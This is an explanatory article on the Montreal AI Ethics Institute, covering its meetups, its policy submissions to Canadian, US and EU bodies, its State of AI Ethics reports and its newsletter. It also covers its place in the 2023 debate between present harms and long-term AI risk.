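# The Montreal AI Ethics Institute and its State of AI Ethics reports

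## Founding, public workshops and policy submissions, 2017 to early 2021

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) is a small Canadian non-profit that promotes what it calls AI ethics literacy, the ability of people without technical training to understand artificial intelligence, question it and take part in decisions about it. Abhishek Gupta, a machine learning engineer who died in 2024, and Renjie Butalid, who then worked at a university centre for entrepreneurs, founded it in 2018. It grew out of public discussion meetings, and in 2020 it began to turn such meetings into written advice for governments and other bodies. It publishes an email newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, and the State of AI Ethics reports, eight volumes of which appeared between June 2020 and November 2026.

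AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in how people build and use AI systems. Responsible AI is the practice, mostly inside companies and governments, of turning ethical principles into rules, tests and procedures. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious accidents or acting against their makers' intentions, and much of it concerns systems more capable than those in use. The terms overlap. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), for instance, treats safety, security and the effects of AI on society as parts of responsible development.

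### Montreal and the meetups

When Gupta began, Montreal already had a large AI laboratory, Mila, founded by Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal professor who later won the Turing Award. Mila is a non-profit research institute that specialises in deep learning, and it had more than 500 researchers by 2020, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2020). The city also had an ethics project, the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI. A group of academics opened its first draft, which proposed seven principles, to online public consultation in November 2017.

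Gupta added regular in-person discussions, open to anyone. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who co-directed the declaration's scientific work, told Akif for *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (2019) that Gupta quickly organised seven meetings to review the declaration's seven principles, and that the institute then wrote a substantive report on it. Dilhac had "no doubt" that this work helped the declaration succeed. Akif describes him as one of Gupta's biggest supporters, and in his praise Dilhac does not identify any wording that the meetings changed.

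Gupta was born in India in 1992, earned a computer science degree at McGill University in 2015 and worked as a software engineer at Ericsson. He was building a startup that used deep learning to predict the outcomes of mental health treatment when the United Nations invited him to its AI for Good summit in 2017. He told Akif that the summit convinced him that one startup could make only a small difference and that the ethics of AI was the bigger problem. By 2019 he was a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, where he sat on the AI ethics review board for commercial software engineering. He kept that job while he ran the institute and listed both affiliations on its policy submissions.

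He worried that the important debates about AI took place behind closed doors and that public events on the subject were mostly lectures. The format of his meetups was a response to both complaints. According to the institute's *In Memoriam* (2024), participants read assigned texts beforehand, discussed them in small groups, and then reconvened to share their conclusions. The reading gave newcomers and specialists a common text to argue from, and the small groups made it harder to just listen. The meetups were free and took place twice a month. Akif reported that an older high school teacher might sit with a young university student and doctoral candidates in AI to argue about self-driving cars. He also reported that the meetups had drawn more than 1,400 participants by March 2019, though it is unclear from the article whether that total counts repeat attendees more than once.

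Butalid met Gupta in early 2017, when Butalid was associate director of McGill's Dobson Centre for Entrepreneurship and Gupta wanted advice on funding an AI ethics community. Butalid recalls in the institute's *Open Letter* (2024) that he told Gupta to build an organisation around the community and let the resources follow. Butalid registered the web domain in May 2018, and the two men sketched out the institute together. Gupta became its public face and principal researcher, while Butalid handled operations, fundraising and partnerships.

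The institute has described this founding in several ways. Its obituary calls Gupta "Founder and Principal Researcher". In the letter, Butalid calls Gupta "our dear friend and founder" and himself "the co-founder", then later refers to them both "as co-founders". The institute's *About* page has the heading "Honoring Our Founder", but the text below it says Gupta "co-founded" the institute. A June 2020 press release, the institute's *Analysis of COVI, Mila's Contact Tracing Application*, names both men as founders but dates the founding to 2017. The most likely explanation is that Gupta started the meetups in 2017 and that he and Butalid turned them into an organisation a year later.

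### From workshop to policy submission

At first Gupta took the meetups' ideas to officials himself, as in December 2018, when he presented them to Canadian government officials and researchers at a G7 conference on AI. When the pandemic moved the meetups online, people outside Montreal could join. The institute then routinely held one or two workshops when a public body published a draft or a set of questions, and its staff wrote a response based on their own analysis and the participants' contributions. The institute's *Public Consultations* page and the submissions record six such workshops between 4 May and 5 July 2020, on Scotland's AI strategy, the publication of risky research, the European Commission's plans for AI, and intellectual property in works made with AI. The institute also advised Canada's privacy commissioner, who had invited it to a closed roundtable, and commented on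 the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for how online platforms moderate content.

The workshops of 13 and 20 May 2020 addressed how AI researchers should publish work that others might use to do harm. The institute held them with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. The question was topical because OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages over worries about misuse, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had just begun to require a statement of each paper's broader impact. The institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which appeared that September, lists Gupta and two colleagues, Camylle Lanteigne and Victoria Heath, as contacts and identifies the participants only as "the AI Ethics community".

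The institute made six recommendations:

- Conferences and journals should use benchmarks or outside expert panels to decide what is too risky to publish, and should keep a record of the papers they reject, with data on the authors that would help to reveal discrimination.
- They should allow longer papers, so that researchers can report experiments that failed and others need not repeat them.
- A network of peers should assess the risks and benefits of new models. Its members could borrow the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and judge a model as if they did not know which place in society they would occupy.
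- Every venue should require an impact statement, because the requirement gives authors a reason to think about consequences. The institute warned that a statement composed after the research was finished could become a mere "ethics stamp".
- Researchers should publish the results and social effects they expect before they start, much as many psychologists now register their hypotheses in advance.
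- Peer reviewers should consider risk, and the riskiest papers should face the strictest requirements.

The institute sketched a scoring method for the last of these. Each risk on a standard list would carry a weight for how dangerous its consequences could be. A reviewer would score each relevant risk from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply the score by the weight, and add up the products. An editor would then average the reviewers' totals. A paper above a fixed threshold would face rejection, further review by outside experts or stricter conditions of publication. The method would let harmless papers pass quickly, but the institute proposed no weights or threshold. Adding up the products also means that many minor risks can count as much as a grave one. Ten risks of weight 1, each with a likelihood of 3, total 30, the same as one risk of weight 10 with that likelihood. The institute conceded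 that the method might pass a dangerous model as low-risk, but it advised publishers to track false positives, which are safe papers that the method flags.

It also discussed seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms. One was a "black market" in which rejected authors release dangerous work elsewhere, without scrutiny. The institute thought this unlikely, since researchers in universities and companies need reputable publications for their careers. Another was that editors could use safety as a pretext to suppress work by marginalised researchers. To address this, the institute proposed a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. This proposal is hard to reconcile with its argument, a few pages earlier, that a rejected paper does less harm because few people notice it.

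In May 2021 the Partnership on AI published its own white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. A footnote mentions the workshop with the institute and links to the institute's report, but none of the 29 outside contributors thanked in the acknowledgements is listed as belonging to the institute. Like the institute, the Partnership wanted peer reviewers to consider consequences, suggested more flexible page limits and a database of expert reviewers, and raised the possibility of sorting research into levels of risk. However, it credited the peer-review proposal to a group of computer scientists who had published it in 2018, and it took the risk levels from biosafety. It also disagreed with the institute on an important point, arguing that ordinary reviewers should judge only how seriously authors had engaged with the consequences, and that a separate panel with different expertise should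 decide whether a paper was too dangerous, because authors who feared rejection would hide the risks they knew of. The footnote shows that the workshop was one of the Partnership's consultations, but it is weak evidence that the institute changed the outcome.

### Advice to Washington and Brussels

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had 15 commissioners and advised the US President and Congress. In July 2020 it published *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, a list of practices for government agencies. The institute held a workshop on the document on 23 September and submitted *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* on 13 January 2021. The practical question was how agencies that had already accepted ethical principles could get their engineers to follow them.

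The institute answered with four proposals, most of which Gupta and his colleagues adapted from software engineering. The first was an exchange where teams would record which techniques they had tried, for instance to reduce bias in a language system, and what had failed. Other teams could subscribe to the topics they needed instead of starting from nothing. The second was "Three Ways of Responsible AI", in which colleagues hold each other to account, give fast and accurate feedback, and keep learning. Practitioners had told the institute that they were given principles without being shown how to apply them in their daily work. The third proposal was a grid that ranked possible violations by likelihood and severity, so that a team with little time could begin with the worst. The fourth was that the tools should show developers only as many choices as they could sensibly make. To measure success,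 the institute suggested adapting a method from engineers who run large websites and time how long a system takes to recover from a failure. An agency could time how long it took to find a bias and send out a corrected model.

Workshop participants' views are easier to identify in this submission than in the one on publication norms. Participants asked how the commission had chosen the agencies that would go first, and they worried repeatedly that agencies would keep their documentation from the public. Some wanted guidance specific to each department. Some were concerned that the commission had not addressed popular ideas about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The institute turned this concern into a request to dispel misrepresentations of superintelligence, a prospect it called distant "and perhaps unlikely". It also urged agencies to ask first whether they needed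 AI at all and to build in ways to switch systems off. It cited Microsoft, Gupta's employer, as an example of a company that shared its expertise.

The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021, less than seven weeks after the institute's submission. The commissioners mention hundreds of discussions with civil society, companies and government in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, but name no contributors. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the practices, has a foreword thanking unnamed representatives of the same sectors and of academia. Neither passage establishes whether anyone used the institute's comments. A shared emphasis on practice over principle would be weak evidence of influence, because the commission's draft already had that emphasis and the institute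 had praised it.

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and invited responses through a questionnaire. After workshops on 27 May and 3 June, the institute sent 15 recommendations in its *Report for the European Commission's Whitepaper on AI 2020* (2020). It called for a ban on facial recognition, a right to appeal against decisions made by AI systems, and similar compulsory standards for all AI systems, whether low-risk or high-risk. It rated public-sector adoption of AI only two out of five for importance because it thought the technology had too many unaddressed ways of failing. It also objected to the phrase "race for global leadership", which it thought would encourage countries to hoard talent and knowledge. The recommendations are not wholly consistent, since they propose a voluntary label for systems that are not high-risk as well as compulsory standards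 for all systems.

### The response to Mila's contact-tracing app

In May 2020 Mila proposed COVI, a phone app to slow the spread of COVID-19. In *COVI White Paper*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2020) explained that phones would detect one another by Bluetooth, and a machine learning model would estimate each user's risk of infection from contacts, symptoms and medical conditions. The app would give users advice suited to their risk but never show them the estimate itself. Users could also volunteer data, without their names, to an independent non-profit that would use it to improve the model and inform public health policy.

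Within weeks the institute published a critical reply. *In Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App* (2020) questioned how far Mila had considered diversity in designing the app, and its assumptions about how people would use the app and how useful it would be. It also raised unanswered questions about transparency, accountability and security. In its press release of 11 June, the institute called the proposal "too vague" on privacy and effectiveness but hoped to begin a constructive dialogue. The institute was evidently willing to criticise the city's dominant laboratory in public, but it was not an opponent of Mila. In its advice to the European Commission, it recommended Canada's network of research centres, including Mila, as a model for Europe.

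COVI was never released to the public. In an addendum of 14 July 2020, Bengio and colleagues reported that the Canadian government had declined to endorse the app and would promote a different one. They did not connect the decision with any critic. Like the institute, OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI, examined the app and published an analysis and recommendations, according to IID's *OBVIA unveils its analysis of the contact notification application offered by Mila*.

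### Whether the workshops spoke for the public

The institute says on its *About* page that its consultations ensure that "the public's voice" reaches policymakers. It makes a more modest case for them on its *Public Consultations* page, arguing that people with first-hand experience of a problem often suggest more practical solutions and that a mixed group brings together several disciplines. This is a good argument for holding workshops whether or not the participants are typical, because one person who has been wrongly refused a benefit may notice a flaw that a room of engineers has missed.

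The workshops do not necessarily show what the public wants, because attendees chose to come and needed free time and an interest in AI ethics. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, draws its members by lot so that they resemble the population. The submissions' own phrase, "the AI Ethics community", therefore describes the participants more accurately than "the public".

In its advice to the US commission, the institute warned against "faux gatekeepers", people who claim to represent a community but never did, or who have lost touch with its needs. It also asked agencies to publish the criteria they used to take diversity into account. The institute's own submissions to the commission and on publication norms do not give the number of people who attended the workshops or their backgrounds.

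## The first six State of AI Ethics reports, June 2020 to February 2022

In June 2020, while still holding its policy workshops, the institute began publishing reports that summarized other people's writing on AI ethics. The first volume, *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), drew on the institute's weekly newsletter and its staff's other research. Most chapters covered one topic, such as privacy or jobs, in two parts. "Go Deep" contained research summaries, which retell a published paper in plain language over a few pages. "Go Wide" contained digests of news articles and blog posts, most a paragraph or two long. From the second volume on, the institute also invited outside experts to write forewords, essays and chapter introductions.

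The reports are closer to an annotated reading list than to the survey of the field their title suggests. The institute did not poll anyone, count incidents or track any indicator from one volume to the next. Gupta addressed the first report to researchers and practitioners who make decisions for their organisations, and promised to help them keep up with a fast-moving field.

He wrote of developments in "this past quarter", and at first the institute published roughly quarterly. Volume 2, *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), came out four months after Volume 1. Volume 3, *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), Volume 4, *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), and Volume 5 (2021) followed at three-month intervals. Volume 6 (2022) came out seven months after Volume 5, and Gupta does not explain the gap in his opening note. The institute now describes the series as annual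 in its list of all the volumes, *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), which is true of Volumes 7 and 8 but not of the first six.

| Volume | Date | Pages* | Main themes | Notable guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | 121 | Bias, disinformation, privacy, jobs, law, security | None |
| 2 | October 2020 | 156 | Society, bias, disinformation, labour, privacy, risk | Danit Gal (United Nations), Rumman Chowdhury (Accenture), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute) |
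| 3 | January 2021 | 186 | Algorithmic injustice, discrimination, labour, misinformation, privacy, social media | Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio (MIT), Steven Mills (Boston Consulting Group) |
| 4 | April 2021 | 189 | Ethical AI, fairness and justice, humans and technology, privacy | Edward Higgs (Essex), Alexa Hagerty (Cambridge), Soraj Hongladarom (Chulalongkorn) |
| 5 | July 2021 | 200 | Creativity, environment, geopolitics | Asim Hussain (Green Software Foundation), Jeffrey Ding (Oxford) |
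| 6 | February 2022 | About 300 | Design and governance, law, trends, privacy, bias, social media | Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA), Michael Klenk (Delft), Kathy Baxter (Salesforce) |

*For Volumes 1 to 5, the last page number in the table of contents.

### From paper to summary

The first research summary in Volume 1 covers *Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020), a paper that had appeared at an AI ethics conference four months earlier. Birhane and van Dijk rejected both the view of some philosophers that intelligent robots may one day deserve rights and the view of others that people should treat robots as slaves. They argued that a human being is a living body among other people, while a robot is an artefact through which people act on the world, much as a blind person uses a cane. They concluded that a robot is not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They added that the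 debate distracts from people whom AI systems already harm through bias, surveillance and badly paid work.

The institute's summary, about two and a half pages long, keeps the practical half of this argument and most of its examples. These include the robot vacuum cleaner that can map a home, the low-paid workers who label images, and the wheelchair user who couldn't get onto the pavement because a delivery robot was in the way. The summary names none of the philosophers, so a reader who wanted to check the opposing case would not know where to look.

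The summary also changes the paper's central claim. Birhane and van Dijk accepted that robot rights would make sense to someone who believes that a human being is a complicated machine, and then attacked that belief. In the summary, they instead concede that if engineers ever build a sentient robot, there will be "no reason to not grant it rights". The paper discusses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were hurting a man who was acting. The summary mistakenly calls it the "Milgram Prison experiment", apparently confusing it with the Stanford prison experiment. It also copies at least one long sentence almost word for word from the paper, without quotation marks.

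The summary appears without the names of the paper's authors or the summariser, and readers had to turn to a list of sources at the back. In Volume 2 the institute printed the original authors' names under each title, and from Volume 3 it usually credited the summariser too. Some authors later summarised their own papers. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, for example, summarised their work on AI policy for Volume 4. This makes misreadings unlikely, but it also removes an independent reader who might have found fault with the paper.

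### How the institute chose its material

In Volume 2, Gupta described the report as an attempt at "curating what we found to be the most insightful" and said that it was not comprehensive. In Volume 6, he wrote that the team had looked for pieces that went beyond the usual coverage or deserved more attention. Neither statement gives the search terms, databases or reasons for leaving papers out that a systematic review would include so that others could repeat the search. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a topic is missing from a volume because little happened or because nobody at the institute came across it.

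The tables of contents show how informal the process was, with several pieces appearing in two consecutive volumes. A paper on reporting the energy use of machine learning is in Volumes 1 and 2, a news article on end-of-life care in Volumes 2 and 3, a paper on algorithmic pricing in Volumes 4 and 5, and a paper on "strategic assets" in Volumes 5 and 6. From Volume 3 on, Gupta wrote all the news digests himself, which gave them a consistent voice but also meant that his reading determined much of what each volume covered.

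In her foreword to Volume 2, Danit Gal, then a technology adviser at the United Nations, praised the reports for cutting through hype and for being free, but called them "mostly Western-focused and facing", a fault she thought most AI ethics projects shared. In his introduction, Gupta complained that discussions of AI ethics concentrated on the West, though he did not apply the complaint to his own selection.

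The institute broadened its subjects more than its sources. Later volumes include summaries on gig workers in Africa, hackathons in Mexico, inequality in the Middle East and the roots of Japanese robotics, and Volume 6 has the series' first text in Spanish. The privacy chapter of Volume 4 has 14 news digests, some of them about China, Uganda or Israel, but the original articles all came from publishers or organisations based in the United States.

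### "The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook"

Volume 3 appeared less than two months after Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. It opens with an essay of about 20 pages on her case by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio, all of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Misogynoir" is Moya Bailey's term for the particular mixture of racism and sexism that Black women face. In Volume 3 the three writers argue that American institutions have met Black women's unwelcome work with the same sequence of responses for centuries:

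1. A Black woman makes a contribution that exposes an injustice, often with tools that carry authority, such as books, statistics or scientific papers.
2. People in power react with disbelief that the work is true, or that she could have produced it.
3. They dismiss and discredit her, and they gaslight her and the public, which means manipulating people into doubting what they know.
4. They erase her and her work from the record.
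5. They put a revised account in its place.

The writers illustrate the sequence with historical cases. Ida B. Wells published evidence of lynchings in her Memphis newspaper in the 1890s and had to leave the city after death threats. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston, had to convince a panel of prominent men that she had written her own poems, and even then no American publisher would accept her book. Zora Neale Hurston refused to rewrite an interview with a survivor of the slave trade in standard English, and her book based on it, *Barracoon*, came out only in 2018, 58 years after her death.

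Gebru's contribution was a paper she co-wrote, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It warned that large language models could damage the environment, lack transparency, draw effort away from other research and help people with bad intentions. According to the essay, Google's internal reviewers approved the paper, but the company's leaders then demanded that she retract it. When she asked for an explanation, the company dismissed her and described her departure as a resignation. The writers identify disbelief in the way managers treated the findings, and discrediting in the public response of Jeff Dean, a senior Google executive. They identify erasure and revisionism in how quickly the company changed its messaging and played down her role as a leader of the team. They consider it new that people could watch this happen. More than 1,100 Google employees and 4,300 researchers signed a protest,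 and nine members of Congress wrote to the company.

The sequence is useful because it is specific enough to check against other cases. The writers apply it to Amazon, whose executives disputed Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji's finding that its facial analysis software was biased by race and gender. However, they chose cases that fit. To show that the pattern is peculiar to Black women, they would need to compare how companies treat other employees who publish unwelcome findings. Their only evidence of this kind is remarks by Gebru's colleagues that Google had treated her differently from other employee activists. The step of disbelief is also the weakest part of the account of Google, since the essay quotes no manager calling the findings untrue, and a company can suppress a paper because it believes the findings.

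### The sponsors of Volume 3

The institute printed this essay in the only one of the six volumes with a page of sponsors at the front. The sponsors were BCG Gamma, Boston Consulting Group's data science arm, and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research laboratory. Steven Mills, Boston Consulting Group's chief AI ethics officer, wrote the volume's foreword, and his colleague Max Santinelli introduced the chapter on the future of AI ethics. Kathryn Hume, the interim head of Borealis AI, introduced the chapter on discrimination.

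One concern is that support may have bought space in the report, and with it a reputation for ethics. Mills's job included advising clients on responsible AI, so a foreword in a respected report was good publicity for a service his firm sold. His foreword is optimistic. He acknowledges that algorithms can spread bias and fake news, but also writes that people and AI together "produce better business outcomes" than either alone.

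The institute printed the firms' logos and named the writers' employers, both in the volume and on its release page, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Jan 2021)* (2021). In his note in Volume 3, Gupta thanked the two firms and said their support helped keep the institute's work free to readers and pay contributors fairly. The institute's website also has a contributions policy, but a general policy can't show how the institute chose the writers for a particular volume. Neither Gupta's note nor the sponsors' page gives the sums involved or states whether the sponsors had a say in the contents.

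The disclosure answers the charge of hidden influence, since readers can discount the three pieces if they wish, but it doesn't show whether the firms would have had those places without paying. The opening essay shows that the institute was willing to publish a fierce attack on a company as powerful as Google, but Google was not a sponsor. Others in the field were also questioning corporate funding. In Volume 4, three months later, the anthropologist Alexa Hagerty reported that a leading conference on fairness in computing had suspended its sponsorship by Google, and she listed research funding among the things that people in AI ethics needed to examine about their own field.

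### A historian on reading faces

Volume 4 opens with an essay by Edward Higgs, a historian at the University of Essex, who observed that historians were mostly missing from the institute's publications. He gives two separate arguments that software said to read character or emotion from a face repeats old mistakes.

The first concerns types. In the late nineteenth century the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso picked out features that struck him in pictures of convicts, such as jug ears and low foreheads, and declared them marks of the born criminal. Francis Galton, an English pioneer of statistics, overlaid photographs of criminals, hoping the blend would reveal the criminal type. The blends looked like ordinary people. Galton took even this failure as confirmation of his theory, concluding that the blends showed the type before a life of crime had coarsened it.

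Higgs objects that Galton assumed what he set out to find. To blend pictures of dogs into an idea of "dog", someone must already know which pictures to leave out. Higgs finds the same circular reasoning in modern research. In 2016 two scientists in China claimed that their system could recognise criminals' faces, but they had compared police photographs with pictures that people had chosen for the web, and critics replied that they had built a smile detector. Another pair of researchers trained a system on dating-site photographs to tell gay people from straight people, which assumes that everyone is permanently one or the other.

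His second case traces the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression, which all humans share. Aristotle thought that the soul was the form of the body, so that a change in one would show in the other. Descartes separated the soul from the body and thought God connected them through the nerves. In 1872, Darwin replaced God with evolution but kept the universal expressions, partly because they helped him argue that all humans belong to one species. Paul Ekman revived Darwin's account in the 1960s and developed a standard code for facial muscle movements. Higgs writes that this code and the theory behind it underlie emotion-reading products, including systems from Amazon, Affectiva and Microsoft.

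Higgs's argument about types is stronger than his historical argument because it identifies an error of reasoning that more data will not fix. The line he traces from Aristotle to Amazon does not refute emotion recognition, since a theory with bad or very old origins may still be true. To refute it, Higgs relies on evidence he mentions only briefly, from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, that people in different cultures read expressions differently and that some emotions produce no expression at all. He acknowledged that his history was mostly Western and invited people from other societies to make their own comparisons.

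### The public panels

The institute held online panels for two of the volumes. In December 2020 Victoria Heath, one of its researchers, moderated a discussion among Gupta and four contributors to Volume 2: Gal, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Rumman Chowdhury of Accenture, and Katya Klinova of the Partnership on AI. According to the institute's list, the audience talked in a live chat, which the institute later published with the resources people recommended.

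The second panel, in May 2021, consisted of Gupta and four contributors to Volume 4: Hagerty, the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, from Bangkok, and Connor Leahy and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who build language models and release them openly. Unusually, it included both people who made large models and people who studied their effects.

Both panels had invited experts and a chat window, which made them closer to a lecture than to the institute's Montreal meetups. In her own essay in Volume 4, Hagerty recommended research in which affected communities take part from the start, and cited a 1969 warning about the "empty ritual of participation", in which people attend but have no power over the result.

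### The carbon cost of AI in Volume 5

Energy use had appeared in Volumes 1, 2 and 4 only as a single paper in a miscellaneous chapter called "Outside the boxes". In Volume 5 it had its own chapter, with four research summaries and three news digests. Gupta was by then chair of the standards working group at the Green Software Foundation, which promotes software that causes less carbon pollution. Asim Hussain, the foundation's chairperson and, like Gupta, a Microsoft employee, wrote the introduction.

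Hussain divides green software into two kinds in Volume 5. Carbon-efficient software does the same job with less electricity or less hardware, and hardware counts because making and scrapping a machine also causes emissions. Carbon-aware software may use just as much electricity, but it runs when and where wind or sun supplies the grid. An engineer might postpone training a model until a windy night.

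Gupta summarised the paper that had started much of this discussion. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated what it costs to train programs that process language. They ran each model for up to a day, measured the power it drew, and combined this with the full training times that its makers had reported. Their formula for the energy used, in kilowatt-hours, was

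energy = 1.58 × *t* × (*p*c + *p*r + *g* × *p*g) / 1000

where *t* is the training time in hours, *p*c and *p*r are the power in watts that the main processors and the memory draw, *g* is the number of graphics processors and *p*g the power that each of them draws. The factor 1.58 covers cooling and other overheads. Multiplying the result by 0.954, the American average, gives pounds of carbon dioxide. One translation model, trained for 84 hours on eight graphics processors, used 201 kilowatt-hours and caused 192 pounds of emissions. An automated search for a better design of such a model caused an estimated 626,155 pounds, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car with its fuel.

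Gupta's summary explains the method correctly and keeps the point that such costs shut out researchers without rich employers. It also contains two errors. He wrote that the researchers had found TPUs, Google's specialised chips, more energy-efficient than graphics processors. They had found them more cost-efficient, and gave no energy figures for TPUs because Google had not published the power draw. He also put the cost of developing one model, through nearly 4,800 training runs, at about $450,000. Strubell and colleagues had estimated between $103,000 and $350,000 for cloud computing and just under $10,000 for electricity. His figure is close to the sum of the low and high cloud estimates, which may be how he arrived at it. He omitted their most concrete policy proposal, a government-funded computing centre that academic researchers could share.

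Gupta ended the summary by recommending the institute's own proposal, SECure, for a social and environmental certificate for AI systems. The confusion between cost and energy matters here because a certificate needs reliable measurements. Another of his summaries in Volume 5 describes an online calculator by Alexandre Lacoste and three colleagues, which uses the hardware, training time and local electricity supply to estimate the emissions from training a model. Location matters most in their examples. A kilowatt-hour caused 20 grams of emissions in Quebec and 736.6 grams in Iowa. Gupta noted that the calculator left out the energy a model uses after training, and that data scientists had to enter the details by hand. He welcomed its successor, CodeCarbon, which records them automatically.

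The other two research summaries reflect less well on this work. Shannon Egan summarised a Greenpeace report on the contracts of Amazon, Microsoft and Google with oil companies. Greenpeace estimated that one Microsoft contract could add 3.4 million tonnes of emissions a year, about a fifth of Microsoft's own footprint. Egan doubted that the companies should simply withdraw, because competitors would replace them, and preferred a carbon tax or a cap on emissions. Gupta's job did not keep this criticism of Microsoft out of the report.

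Sarah Grant summarised a paper in which Peter Dauvergne argues that efficiency gains almost always lead to more production and consumption. If he is right, Hussain's carbon-efficient software could lower the emissions of each task while total emissions kept rising. The chapter contains both views, but neither Hussain's introduction nor Grant's comments on the paper connect them.

### From the pandemic to governance

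The themes of the six volumes followed current events. Volume 1 covered the pandemic at length, with papers on contact-tracing apps and articles on coronavirus surveillance, and had two chapters on disinformation. Gebru's dismissal dominated Volume 3 and was still a subject in Volumes 4 and 5. The institute also published more of its own opinions over time. In Volume 5, Gupta added a section called "What we're thinking", which he said readers had requested. It opened with his advice on weighing trade-offs and designing systems that can adapt.

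By Volume 6 the emphasis had moved to companies and lawmakers. The report has a separate chapter on laws and regulations, and a new chapter on design and governance with 17 research summaries on subjects such as certification, auditing and corporate governance. The chapters on privacy and social media have only news digests. The institute also relied more on outsiders, thanking a network of 19 contributors in Volume 6, compared with four external summarisers in Volume 3. On the release page, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6)* (2022), it called the chapter on trends a "must-read" for anyone bringing AI ethics into an organisation. Gupta advised readers daunted by the report's almost 300 pages to get a drink, open the table of contents and click on any title that caught their eye.

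## The newsletter and the dispute over present harms and long-term risk, 2022 to 2024

After Volume 6 the institute published no report for more than three and a half years, and *The AI Ethics Brief* became its main output. According to its *Sitemap* for 2020, the institute had sent out 36 numbered issues by the end of that year. If they went out weekly, the first appeared in about April. The institute still called the Brief weekly in 2023, but the *Sitemap* for that year lists only 23 issues, and 16 more followed in 2024. From December 2024 the Brief came out every two weeks.

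Anyone could read the newsletter for free, but the institute asked those who could afford it to pay, which it called a "Wikipedia-style tipping model". *AI Ethics Brief #115*, the last issue of 2022, listed payments starting at $5 a month. In 2023 the institute offered three free months of the paid subscription to readers who recruited 25 others. In the institute's open letter of December 2024, Butalid reported over 15,000 subscribers and set a goal of 100,000, but he did not say how many of them paid. By November 2025 the institute counted over 20,000.

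Gupta had by then left Microsoft for Boston Consulting Group, one of the sponsors of Volume 3. He used issue #115 to advertise two vacancies on his responsible AI team there.

That issue took about 38 minutes to read. It contained two essays under the heading "What we're thinking", four research summaries, and three news digests, each divided into "What happened", "Why it matters" and "Between the lines". It also linked to an entry in the Living Dictionary, the institute's online glossary. In 2023 the institute added readers' questions and polls to the Brief. By *AI Ethics Brief #141*, in early 2024, the newsletter also included notes on new laws and a column of practical advice.

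### An issue from 2023

*AI Ethics Brief #128*, published in the weeks before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, opens with a reader's question about why some generative AI products attract more users than others. The institute answers that ease of use may matter as much as the underlying model. It cites ChatGPT's saved conversations and Chinese chatbots that offer ready-made prompts, including one from Baidu with an internal network where users share prompts. It then polls readers on whether China should attend the summit. Later, the institute asks who should take part in discussions of AI governance, and complains that mixed groups of engineers, officials and business people tend to lose momentum after the first meeting.

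The three research summaries cover methods of sharing health data without exposing patients, users' trust in an image-recognition app, and the use of language models to write personalised phishing emails cheaply and in bulk. Each is a short paragraph with a link to a longer text on the website. The news digests cover access to AI models, a new kind of licence for these models, and the danger that models trained on AI-generated text and pictures will get worse.

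The heading "What we're thinking" covers two essays, one on the damage that image generators do to artists and one on the film *Oppenheimer*. An outsider wrote the *Oppenheimer* essay, and the essay on image generators still contains the phrase "In this paper, we review", left over from an academic abstract. The heading is therefore a poor guide to the institute's own opinions, including its position on the dispute that divided AI researchers that year.

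### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio is listed first among its prominent signatories. His institute announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and IVADO, another Montreal research organisation, publicly backed the letter in its own *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

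The signatories argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could reliably understand or control. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so a pause only makes sense if all of them stop together. Societies usually learn to manage a technology from its accidents, but they could not learn from one that killed everyone, so the precautions have to come first.

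Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* replied to the letter within days. They objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and "ignores the actual harms" (quoted in Upcarta's *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, 2023). By these they meant worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of all-powerful machines also made the companies' products seem more impressive and obscured who was responsible for them. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their systems produce.

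According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), a one-sentence statement followed on 30 May. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed it, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Risk* that experts found it difficult to voice their most severe worries and that a short text would show how many shared them.

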